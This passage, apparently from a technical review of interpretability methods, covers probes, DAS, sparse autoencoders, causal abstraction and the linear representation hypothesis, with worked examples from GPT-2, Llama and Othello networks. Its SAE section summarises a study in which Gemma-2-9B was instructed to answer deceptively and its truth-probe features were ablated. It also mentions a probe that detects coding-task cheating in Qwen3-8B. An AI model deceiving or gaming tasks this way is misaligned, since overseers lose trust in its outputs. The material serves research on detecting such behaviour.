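| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

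On the belief-state transformer, the unregularised probe decodes best, but moving activations along its directions barely changes the output. For this network, the table gives the larger of the two principal angles between the probe's plane and the DAS plane. That angle is close to 90°, so at least one direction in the probe's plane is almost perpendicular to the whole DAS plane.

That angle may exaggerate the problem, because 91.5% of the unregularised probe's squared weight lies along a single direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$. A variance this small is probably rounding error. The transformer's final normalisation step subtracts the average of the 64 coordinates, which by itself prevents variation along one direction.

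On birth years, the unregularised probe's intervention loss of 13.7 equals the loss without an intervention. The root-mean-square error falls from 3.7 decades without an intervention to 2.7 with ridge and 2.5 with DAS, so even the best single direction gives only partial control. The DAS direction is also a poor probe, since its probe loss of 0.689 on labels with a variance of 1 corresponds to an $R^2$ of only 0.31.

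Testing on held-out data would reveal the problem in Llama but not in the belief-state transformer. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the names in Llama, the unregularised probe's loss rose from 0.05 on the training names to 0.38 on the others, while the ridge probe's loss barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.28. On held-out sequences in the belief-state transformer, the unregularised probe had less than a tenth of the ridge probe's loss, but it still could not be used to steer the network. Choosing the penalty by held-out accuracy would have selected the wrong probe in that case, so Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by the effect of interventions.

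### What the variance of a direction does not settle

The derivation shows why unregularised regression can pick the wrong direction, but it doesn't identify the right one. A network could store a feature along a low-variance direction if later layers amplify it, and ridge regression would then suppress that direction. Emneby and colleagues say their theory does not show that ridge finds the directions a network uses, or that these directions have high variance. The theory also covers only regression on numerical labels, while most probes are logistic classifiers.

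Ridge regression also does not simply favour the directions with the highest variance. In Llama, the best ridge probe mostly ignores the first principal component, whose variance is about 6,700 times that of the probe's own direction. As the penalty grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances with the label, so a high-variance direction uncorrelated with the label still gets no weight.

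This limit also explains an apparent conflict with Haufe and colleagues, who argue that regularisation does not make a classifier's weights interpretable. Increasing the ridge penalty turns a least-squares probe's weights from the filter towards the activation pattern, but a penalty chosen for accurate prediction can leave them far from the pattern. In their simulation, such a penalty on a logistic classifier raised the correlation between its weights and the true pattern from 0.44 to 0.76, still far below the correlation for the corrected patterns. The activation pattern isn't always the best direction for interventions either. In Llama, the ridge direction moved closer to the DAS direction as the penalty grew, and then away from it.

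A swap along a direction with little variance is also small, because two inputs hardly differ there. If the swap has no effect, the network does not depend on the natural variation along that direction, though it might respond to a larger change. The unregularised probe might also have spread its weight over directions that matter only in combination. Emneby and colleagues checked for this in Llama by running DAS within the span of the 100 principal components with the largest probe weights, which held about 35% of the squared weight. They found no direction along which a swap noticeably changed the output.

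### Sparse autoencoders and the parts of a probe's direction

Another way to compare a probe with the network is to divide the activation into smaller parts and test which of them affect the output. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns a large set of directions $d_i$ and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

One part of the SAE computes the strengths $f_i$ from the activation, and another reconstructs the activation by adding up the directions, weighted by these strengths. Training rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping most strengths at zero. A direction and its strength are together called an *SAE feature*. Researchers often try to name SAE features after the inputs that activate them, but training uses no labels, so an SAE feature need not match any human concept.

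A probe's score also divides into contributions from the SAE features:

$$w^\top h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i)$$

The dot product $w^\top d_i$ measures how closely an SAE feature's direction aligns with the probe. The feature's contribution to the score also depends on its strength $f_i$, so a closely aligned feature that is rarely active contributes little.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used this decomposition in *Decodability is Not Causality* to study an existing truth probe. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google, factual statements and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They ranked the 16,384 SAE features at layer 20 twice, first by alignment with the probe and then by how much small changes in each feature affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though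 chance would give fewer than one.

They then removed groups of SAE features by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the activation:

- **Shared** SAE features, near the top of both rankings, changed 13% of the answers when they removed 16 of them and 27% when they removed 54.
- **Probe-only** SAE features, which ranked high for the probe but not for the model's answer, changed 6%.
- **Random** SAE features changed 1%.

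The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changed answers did not come from a general breakdown. Removing the probe-only SAE features changed the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared features, but changed fewer answers.

The difference was smaller in a stricter test, in which Tiwari and colleagues chose the SAE features using half of the statements and removed them on the other half. Removing the shared features changed 12.2% of the answers, and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5%. Removing more features did not always change more answers. Removing all 126 shared features in their largest selection changed only 10% of the answers, because the lower-ranked features pushed the answer the other way.

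Despite the paper's title, the probe's direction as a whole was causal, since projecting it out of the activation changed 18.1% of the answers. Removing the 16 SAE features most closely aligned with it changed about 6%, so a researcher who tested only those features would have underestimated the direction's effect.

Alignment alone leaves out how active each SAE feature is. Tiwari and colleagues also selected 16 SAE features by their contributions to the probe's score, which depend on both alignment and activation strength. Removing these features changed 17.6% of the answers, almost as many as removing the whole direction, although only three of the features were among the 16 most closely aligned. Haufe and colleagues' correction similarly combines a probe's weights with information about how the activations vary.

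In a test of 800 statements, removing 16 shared SAE features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so removing the features did not restore honest answers. The features evidently pushed the model towards answering "True", whether or not the statement was true.

Tiwari and colleagues chose a truth probe whose training has no adjustable penalty because the most important SAE features of the alternative, a logistic probe, changed with the penalty. The logistic probe's training accuracy was at least 98% at every penalty they tried, but the unregularised and most strongly regularised versions shared only four of their top thirty SAE features. Accuracy alone therefore could not determine which SAE features the probe "relies on".

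The method also requires an SAE that preserves the information the probe uses. For a different probe, which detects cheating on coding tasks in Qwen3-8B, the SAE's reconstruction kept only 26% of the probe's score. Removing SAE features changed about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstructed activations but almost none on the real ones. An ablation that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged may then have missed most of what the probe detects.

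### Detecting, steering and removing

A direction used for detection only has to separate the examples, so weights that cancel noise are an advantage as long as the noise keeps the same form. If $x_2$ changes from $n$ to $2n$ in new data, the probe $x_1 - x_2$ returns $s - n$ instead of $s$. A detector therefore needs testing on data from the setting where people will use it, but its direction does not need to be causal.

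Steering requires a direction along which later layers respond. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested how far the two purposes diverge in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They built a series of directions for two-class labels,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the class averages, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives a classifier that cancels noise, and a very large one gives the difference between the class averages. They compared the steering effects at equal side effects, measured by how much each intervention changed the model's predictions on unrelated text, so that no direction could win just by disturbing the model more.

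In three language models, the best directions for detecting truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference between class averages had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.89. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best $\lambda$ for steering was larger than the best $\lambda$ for detection. For truthfulness, a direction close to the best probe steered only 21–64% as strongly as the difference between class averages.

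When Sadeghi and Becker used the same text for probing and steering on sentiment, directions near the detection end steered only 22–54% as strongly as the difference between class averages. The best probe had at first seemed to steer about as well as that difference, but the probe used whole reviews, while the steering prompts contained only their first 24 words and a closing phrase. Sadeghi and Becker advise against reusing a probe's direction for steering without checking how well it steers.

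Some features may have no useful steering direction. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports seven attempts to find a direction that makes a model answer correctly more often, including attempts using a probe's weights and the difference between average activations for successful and unsuccessful answers. None had a consistent effect on held-out questions, although the tests were small. Even if a probe can predict whether an answer will be right, moving the activation along the probe's direction does not necessarily supply the missing knowledge or calculation.

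Removing a feature requires both the probe's direction and the pattern. In the two-coordinate example, projecting out the probe's direction $(1, -1)$ leaves both coordinates equal to $n + s/2$. If $s$ and $n$ have the same variance, a new probe can still predict $s$ with an $R^2$ of 0.2. Projecting out the pattern $(1, 0)$ removes $s$ completely, but it also deletes the noise in $x_1$, which may be a feature the network uses for something else.

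The solution is to measure the feature with the filter and subtract it along the pattern. For a single numerical label, the LEACE formula reduces to exactly this:

$$\tilde{h} = h - a\,w^\top (h - \bar{h})$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation, $w$ contains the weights of the unregularised least-squares probe, and $a$ is the probe's activation pattern. If $s$ and $n$ have mean zero, the result in the example is $(n, n)$, which removes $s$ and leaves $n$ unchanged. The formula needs accurate estimates of both $w$ and $a$, but estimates of $w$ are unreliable when the sample is small and the activations vary little in many directions.

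## From a causal effect to a claim about the computation

When a swap along some direction changes a network's output as predicted, the feature has a causal effect, but its role in the computation is still unknown. To determine that role, a researcher has to write down a proposed computation and check whether interventions on the network have the same results as interventions on the proposal.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

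A simple sentence-completion task has become a test case for this method. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used it to argue that successful swaps can mislead, and Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defended the swaps. The model reads a sentence such as "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. An algorithm with one intermediate variable, $P$, can do this:

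1. Set $P$ to 1 if the repeated name is the first of the two names, and to 2 if it is the second.
2. Output the other name: the second if $P = 1$, the first if $P = 2$.

John is the second name, so $P = 2$ and the algorithm outputs "Mary". In the source sentence, "When Alice and Bob went to the park, Alice gave a ball to", $P = 1$. If we give the first sentence this value of $P$, the algorithm outputs that sentence's second name, "John", which is the right answer to neither sentence. An intervention that copied the source's answer would produce "Bob" and fail the test.

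A network matches the algorithm if some part $V$ of its activation behaves like $P$. The network has to give the algorithm's answers on ordinary inputs, and for every base input $b$ and source input $s$, swapping $V$ has to give the same answer as swapping $P$:

$$N\big(b;\ V \leftarrow V(s)\big) = A\big(b;\ P \leftarrow P(s)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the network's answer and $A$ is the algorithm's. If the two answers match for every intervention the algorithm allows, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. In practice, researchers test a sample of pairs and report *interchange-intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of pairs for which the answers match. Wu and colleagues say that an algorithm with 100% IIA faithfully explains the network's behaviour under the swaps performed, but that scores this high are uncommon.

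The choice of pairs affects the score. If both sentences in a pair have the same value of $P$, the swap should change nothing, so even a direction with no effect passes. If half the pairs have the same value and half have different values, such a direction would score about 50% on an accurate network. Both papers report scores close to zero for directions with no effect.

The choice of $V$ also needs limits. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that almost any network matches any algorithm if any function can be used to pick out $V$. DAS restricts the function to a rotation of the activation space.

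### Dormant pathways

According to Makelov and colleagues, a swap along a direction works only if the direction's value differs between the two inputs and changing that value can change the output. A direction that carries the feature in ordinary runs meets both conditions. But so does the sum of two unrelated directions, one that varies without affecting the output, which they call *disconnected*, and one that could affect the output but normally doesn't vary, which they call *dormant*.

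Their smallest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x) \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The signal travels through $h_3$. The output ignores $h_1$, which is disconnected, and $h_2$ is always 0, so it is dormant. Take a base input of 1 and a source input of 5. Swapping $h_3$ changes the output to 5, as it should. Swapping along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ does the same:

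$$(1,\ 0,\ 1) \to (3,\ 2,\ 1) \qquad y = 2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$$

The difference between the inputs comes from $h_1$, and the swap moves half of it into $h_2$, which then changes the output. On ordinary inputs, no signal reaches the output this way. If the researcher swaps $h_1$ and $h_2$ completely instead, the activation becomes $(5, 0, 1)$ and the output stays at 1.

This can easily happen in the MLP layers of a transformer. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, each MLP has 3,072 hidden units and writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation cannot affect anything later. An MLP also reads the residual stream, so any feature in the stream tends to be detectable in those disconnected dimensions. And since the MLP can write in every direction of the stream, some combination of its units will produce whatever signal the later layers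 respond to. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect a misleading direction in nearly every MLP between two components that exchange a feature, even if the MLP takes no part in the task.

They tested this on the name task. According to earlier work they cite, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 Small signal the position of the repeated name, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups and contributes little. DAS still found a direction in that MLP, and swaps along it pushed the model towards the wrong name on new sentences with different names, objects and templates.

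The table compares it with a direction that DAS found in the residual stream after layer 8. The figures give the share of the model's preference for the correct name that each swap removed:

$$1 - \frac{d_{\text{after}}}{d_{\text{before}}}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two names' scores before the softmax. At 0% nothing has changed, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name on average.

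| Part swapped | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part of that direction | 0% | 13.9% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Every part of the residual stream is connected to some later layer, so "connected" there means readable by the three main heads that copy the name. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and swapping the whole activation works about as well. The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the right answer.

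The same thing happened with facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. Swaps along one direction of an MLP made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared without the disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues also show that such swaps are closely related to a method that edits facts by slightly changing an MLP's weights. This may explain why these edits work even in layers where other tests find no sign of the fact. A researcher could easily take a successful edit as evidence of where the model stores the fact.

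### The reply and what remains disputed

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion", arguing that the test for disconnected parts would also rule out directions that both sides accept, such as $h_3$ in the small network. The output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$, so the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ splits into a connected part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$. With the inputs 1 and 5, a swap along $h_3$ gives an output of 5, but by their calculation a swap along the connected part alone gives only 1.8.

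The low figure comes from using the connected part at its reduced length. An ordinary swap replaces the whole component along a direction, regardless of the vector's length. Since the connected part points along the output weights, an ordinary swap along it gives the full effect of 5. But $(1, 1, 0)$ also passes, because its connected part points the same way. The test cannot distinguish the two directions in a network with a single output. In GPT-2, where the connected space has hundreds of dimensions, the test does distinguish the MLP direction from the residual-stream direction.

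Their more general point is that activations vary with the inputs, and nothing keeps this variation out of the dimensions that later weights ignore. A direction that really carries a feature will therefore usually have some disconnected part. The objection to the MLP direction is that most of its effect depends on that part.

Wu and colleagues also question whether the MLP direction works at all. Swaps along it changed the model's answer to the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, and they regard an IIA that low as a failure to find any structure. A swap can remove a large share of the model's preference for the correct name without changing its answer. For example, if the model gives the correct name a probability of 0.505 and a swap lowers it to 0.5025, about half the preference is gone, but the answer is the same. GPT-2's preference on this task is much stronger, at odds of about 33 to 1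 on average, and removing 46.7% of it would still leave odds of about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection. They argue that several components usually contribute to the same signal, and that three with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer.

The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. DAS learned a separate direction for each pair of facts, and the evaluation tested each direction on the pair it was trained on. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, and many directions could do that. Wu and colleagues would instead train on many facts and test on new ones.

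The two groups agree on the main measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they found an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They disagree about what to call a route that has an effect only during an intervention. In the small network, the output can be rewritten as

$$y = (h_1 + h_2) - (h_1 - h_2) + h_3$$

On ordinary inputs, each of the three terms has size $x$, so the network computes $x - x + x$. On this description, $h_1 + h_2$ carries the input all along, but $h_1 - h_2$ cancels it. The swap along $(1, 1, 0)$ changes the first term but not the second. Wu and colleagues consider this a second true description of the network, and would welcome real cases as discoveries about a network's causal structure.

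Makelov and colleagues accept that the second description is possible and that there is no agreed definition of the true explanation, but they think this description is unlikely to hold for real networks. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they could find a direction with an even stronger effect, so the direction's existence is little evidence of what the MLP learned. The description would also require almost every MLP along the way to contain strong signals that cancel almost exactly. Their argument assumes that attention heads and MLPs are the right units for describing a network, since a description that mixed activations from several components could make the same direction look natural.

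Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) argue in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that the dispute goes away once each side says what its explanation is for. Someone who wants to predict or control the output can use the MLP direction, but it needs further checks before anyone relies on it to learn which route the network takes on ordinary inputs. Two easy checks are swapping the whole component and swapping only the connected part. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything later layers receive at that position passes through it.

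### Necessary, readable and repairable attention heads

A researcher might hope to avoid such mistakes by combining several kinds of evidence. Philip Quirke tested a common combination in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, using attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and clock times. Quirke asked four questions about the selected heads:

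- **Necessity:** does setting the head's output to zero harm the answers?
- **Decodability:** can a linear probe read from the head what the prompt asks for?
- **Same-prompt repair:** after the ablation, does putting the head's original activation back restore the answer?
- **Cross-prompt transfer:** does moving the activation into a prompt that asks for a different operation make the model perform the source's operation?

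The last is an interchange intervention, with the requested operation as the intermediate variable. Clock times in Qwen looked like a promising case. The prompts asked what time it would be some hours after or before a given time. Ablating the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats, which divides its probability by about 6.5, compared with a drop of at most 0.486 nats on any other kind of prompt. Most of the effect on the prompt side came from one head in the first layer. Restoring this head's activation at the prompt's tokens reversed 82% of the damage from ablating it, compared with only 6% when the activation was restored where the model writes the answer.

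Quirke then moved the activation from a prompt asking for addition into one asking for subtraction. This made the source prompt's answer more likely, but that answer gained even more in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. The increase alone therefore doesn't show that the activation transferred addition.

| Measurement | First-layer head | All five heads |
|---|---|---|
| Damage repaired at prompt positions | 0.82 | 0.72 |
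| Damage repaired at answer positions | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Rise in source answer, different operation | 1.209 nats | 1.328 nats |
| Rise in source answer, same operation | 1.338 nats | 1.600 nats |

The transferred activation also boosted unrelated answers that had the right format. It evidently carried general information about the source prompt, such as the times mentioned in it, and there is no sign that it carried the operation separately. Repair could not have revealed this, because restoring a head's own activation in the same prompt brings back everything the head normally supplies together.

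Other heads failed because their activations had almost no effect when moved to another prompt. One head in Mistral affected answers about dates, and restoring it repaired all the damage, but moving its activation changed the source answer's log-probability by only 0.001. In Llama, a head for comparisons had a repair score of 1.04 but a transfer effect of −0.02. None of the eight heads or groups of heads that passed the first three tests showed a clean transfer.

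Decodability was the least informative of the four. Probes on the selected heads identified the type of prompt with accuracies of 0.76 to 0.93, but randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the types at least as well. Quirke therefore could not have used probe scores to identify which heads mattered.

Despite these failures, the heads may still play a part in selecting the operation. The target prompt still contains the word "before", and other heads can still read it. If several heads carry the operation together, changing one of them may not be enough to change the operation, just as removing one of Mueller's two rocks does not save the bottle. The full transfer test, with matched controls, also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt type.

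To check whether the method could detect a transferable state, Quirke tried it where one was known to exist. A *function vector*, an average activation that signals a task, raised Qwen's success on comparisons from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open. It had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, as prompts do in the transfer tests. A second control used a tiny transformer trained to add and subtract. In one of three training runs, the network developed a compact signal for the operation, and intervening on it raised the share of switched answers from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the best random control. The other two runs developed no such strong signal, so they could not test the method.

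Neither control shows that the method would find an operation carried by attention heads in a large model given an explicit instruction. A failed transfer is therefore a reason not to claim that a head carries a reusable operation, but it is much weaker evidence that no part of the model carries one.

Another experiment was closer to how probes are usually used. In prompts such as $(a + b) \times c$, a direction in Qwen's residual stream distinguished addition from subtraction very well. Quirke added this direction while the model answered, to try to change addition into subtraction and vice versa. The model gave the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials for each intervention, so the true rate for each is below about 11% with 95% confidence. One of the two interventions had almost no effect of any kind, so only the null result for the other provides much evidence.

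### Pinned pieces in a chess network

A control can also be too easy to beat. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) examines a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays chess without searching through future moves. The model predicts which of several value ranges, or buckets, describes a player's chances, and uses these predictions to choose moves. The probe tested for *absolute pins*, in which a piece may not move because that would expose its own king to attack.

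The probe did far better than classifiers on the raw board, probes on an untrained network and probes on random labels, so it passed the main checks on whether a trained network makes a feature available. Shifting activations along the pin direction also changed the predicted values. An analyst who stopped there would have concluded that the network uses pins to evaluate positions.

Two further controls made this conclusion doubtful. The first used a *placebo* direction for a broader property, whether a king is in line with a bishop, rook or queen. Every pin requires such a line, but most of these lines don't involve a pin. Shifts along the placebo direction had a larger effect than shifts of the same size along the pin direction, although the two directions were nearly perpendicular. The network may still use pins, but the size of the effect can't be evidence for pins in particular if a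 related direction has a larger effect. A random direction would not have revealed the problem, because most random directions in a large activation space don't correspond to anything the network responds to.

In the second control, the recommended move rarely changed, even though the value bucket changed much more often. A shift can easily change the bucket without changing the move. For example, if it lowers the value of the best move from 0.62 to 0.55 and that of the second-best from 0.58 to 0.51, both values may fall into new buckets, but the network still recommends the same move.

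A claim about the computation would need a more specific prediction than a general shift in value. For example, a pinned knight cannot recapture, so if the network works out the consequences of pins, making a free knight look pinned should raise the value of capturing the pieces the knight defends and change the value of other moves less.

Probe accuracy and the effect of the interventions also peaked at different layers, both in this network and in a version with 9 million parameters. Choosing the layer with the most accurate probe would have missed the layer where interventions had the largest effect.

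### Several algorithms for one network

Even a perfect IIA does not rule out other explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could list and test every candidate explanation. Their first example network has two hidden layers of three units each and computes *exclusive or* (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match them to the network's units with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

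A network with a single hidden layer shows how this can happen. For inputs $a$ and $b$, let

$$h = \big(a,\ b,\ \max(0,\, a + b - 1)\big)$$

and let the answer be 1 if $h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3$ is greater than 0.5. The third unit is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Here are two algorithms with one intermediate variable each:

| Algorithm | Intermediate variable | Answer is 1 if |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude both | $M$: both inputs are 1 | at least one input is 1 and $M$ is 0 |
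| Check each side | $Q$: $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0 | $Q$ is 1, or $b$ is 1 and $a$ is 0 |

For all 16 pairs of base and source, swapping $h_3$ between inputs gives the answer the first algorithm predicts for $M$, and swapping along the direction $(1, 0, -1)$ gives the answer the second predicts for $Q$. For example, if the base is $a = 1, b = 0$ and the source is $a = 0, b = 0$, the second swap produces the activation $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$. The sum is −0.5, so the answer is 0, as it should be when $Q$ changes from 1 to 0.

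Both algorithms fit because the same sum has two readings:

$$h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3 = (h_1 - h_3) + (h_2 - h_3)$$

On the left, the network adds the inputs and subtracts the case where both are 1. On the right, it adds two terms that each detect one input without the other. A researcher who tested only one algorithm would get a perfect score and have no reason to look for the other.

The problem grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700 among networks that had any. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one. Finding a subset of the network that could do the task first, and then interpreting it, didn't give a unique answer either. In the XOR example, 85 different subsets could do the task alone, and each had over 500 consistent interpretations on average.

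These counts probably overstate the disagreement, since many of the matches place the same algorithm in different units. That difference matters more for learning where a step happens than for learning what the steps are. The networks are also tiny and their inputs have only four combinations, which leaves few observations for ruling out explanations. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone still had 3,209 subsets that worked.

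Preferring the simplest explanation helps only a little. Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra component is enough reason to dismiss a quite different algorithm. They see more promise in applying causal abstraction in full. IIA tests only the parts of the network matched to the algorithm, while full causal abstraction also requires showing that the remaining parts have no effect on the behaviour.

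*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) similarly requires an explanation's predicted intermediate values to agree closely with the activations at each layer, because an explanation can match a network's outputs without matching its steps. In the network above, this favours the first algorithm, since the third unit computes $M$ directly and no single unit computes $Q$. But that is an advantage only if individual units are the right places to look for these values, and DAS exists because features are often spread over many units.

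Swaps give the most useful evidence when the rival algorithms would produce different answers. Suppose a model answers "London" when asked where the author of *Frankenstein* was born. It might look up Mary Shelley's birthplace, or it might just give a well-known city in her country. Swapping in James Joyce from a question about *Ulysses* should produce "Dublin" either way, so we can't use that result to tell which algorithm the model uses. Swapping in Jane Austen from a question about *Pride and Prejudice* is more useful, provided the model knows she was born in the village of Steventon. It should then answer "Steventon" if it looks up birthplaces and "London" if it only uses the country.

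Some rival descriptions give the same result for every possible swap because they are the same computation written in two ways, like $x$ and $x - x + x$. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where two formulations describe different underlying quantities but predict the same motions. No intervention can distinguish such descriptions unless we also assume which parts of the network count as its variables.

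## What the assumption of linear representation contributes

Distributed alignment search looks for a feature in a rotated set of coordinates, and a linear probe looks for it along a direction, so either method can miss a feature that a network encodes in another way. Researchers usually justify limiting the search like this with the *linear representation hypothesis*, the claim that networks encode features as directions in activation space. The hypothesis has several versions, which support different steps in an argument based on a probe's results.

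### Versions of the hypothesis

Elhage and colleagues popularised the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* counts 612 papers that had used it by December 2025, 447 of them from 2025. Many of these papers cite the hypothesis to justify a linear method such as probing or steering, without testing it.

The *strong* version of the linear representation assumption holds that every feature a network uses is a direction, and the *weak* version holds that some features are. In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed a *causal* version based on pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". Its three forms concern the subspace the pairs share, measurement with a linear probe, and intervention with a steering vector.

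| Version | Step it would support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Strong: all features are directions | From a failed linear probe to "the network does not use this feature" | Whether a linear probe can read every direction |
| Weak: some features are directions | Trying a linear probe at all | Whether the feature in question is one of them |
| Causal, subspace form: all pairs for a concept share a subspace | From the pairs used to find a direction to new pairs | Whether the network uses the direction |
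| Causal, measurement form: a linear probe can measure the concept | Reading the concept from new activations | Whether a given probe tracks the concept or a confound |
| Causal, intervention form: adding a vector changes the concept | From a known direction to control of the output | Whether a probe's weights give that direction |

Even the strong version does not fully support the step from a failed probe to an absent feature. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes the hypothesis as

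$$h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, $z_i(x)$ is the feature's strength on input $x$, and only a few strengths are above zero for any input. This formula describes how the network writes features into an activation. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats linear reading as a second, separate claim. Shi and colleagues' example $h = f_1 - f_2$ satisfies the formula, with directions $1$ and $-1$, yet no linear probe reads either feature well.

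The strong version also has few defenders in its fullest form. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) considers it almost certainly false that transformer language models encode all features as universal, disentangled directions, although a direction approximates many human-interpretable features over a useful range. No counterexample can refute the weak version, because a defender can always reply that the feature was not one of the "some" it covers. The weak version therefore cannot serve as a premise about an untested feature.

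### Why the main theorems cover only the last layer

The causal version has mathematical support, but only for the last layer. Park and colleagues assume that the model computes the probability of the next token $y$ as

$$P(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(h_L(x)^\top u_y\big)$$

where $h_L$ is the final activation and $u_y$ is the output vector for the token. Taking the ratio of two probabilities removes the softmax:

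$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = h_L(x)^\top (u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}})$$

The right-hand side is a linear probe that exactly measures the difference between the model's logits for "queen" and "king". Adding a vector $v$ to the activation changes that difference by exactly $v^\top(u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}})$. The equation holds for any network with this output layer, even an untrained one. Park and colleagues' theorems add conditions under which one direction works for a whole concept, such as gender, and not just one pair of words.

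After a middle layer, the activation still passes through attention and MLPs, which are nonlinear, so a direction that measures a concept there may not control it. The last-layer theorems therefore do not justify a probe at a middle layer. Yet most probing and steering takes place in the middle layers, where experiments also find the strongest linear effects. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* cites a study in which probing and steering for six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Nobody has fully explained why the middle layers do better than the last.

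Evidence that a model represents one feature linearly also does not show that it represents another feature linearly. The survey describes experiments in which Merullo and colleagues tested whether a linear map could turn a subject's activation into that of a related object in GPT-J and OLMo 7B. This worked for pairs that often occur together in the training data, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives.

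### A version that evidence could refute

The survey's authors propose replacing the general hypothesis with separate claims about single features. A researcher first fixes the model, the layer and position, the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs, the feature $y_f$, a loss $\ell_f$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The feature has a linear representation there if some weights $W$ and offset $b$ satisfy

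$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\ell_f(W h(x) + b,\ y_f(x))\big] \le \varepsilon$$

The network uses the representation if a specified intervention on it produces the corresponding change in the output.

A single experiment can refute such a claim. For example, a best possible accuracy of 80% refutes the claim that a linear probe identifies a book's author at layer 16 with at least 95% accuracy. But the first half of the definition is just decodability with the conditions written out. Once a researcher has trained a successful probe, saying that the feature has a linear representation adds no information. Even the random BERT that Méloux and colleagues probed has a linear representation of sentiment under this definition if the tolerance is loose enough.

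### The Othello-playing networks

A network trained on the board game Othello is the best-known case where a linear probe failed with one set of labels and succeeded with another. In Othello, two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour.

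Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The input listed only the squares played, such as "C5", with no board or rules. The network's top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. When they excluded one of the four possible opening moves from the training games, the error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised sequences.

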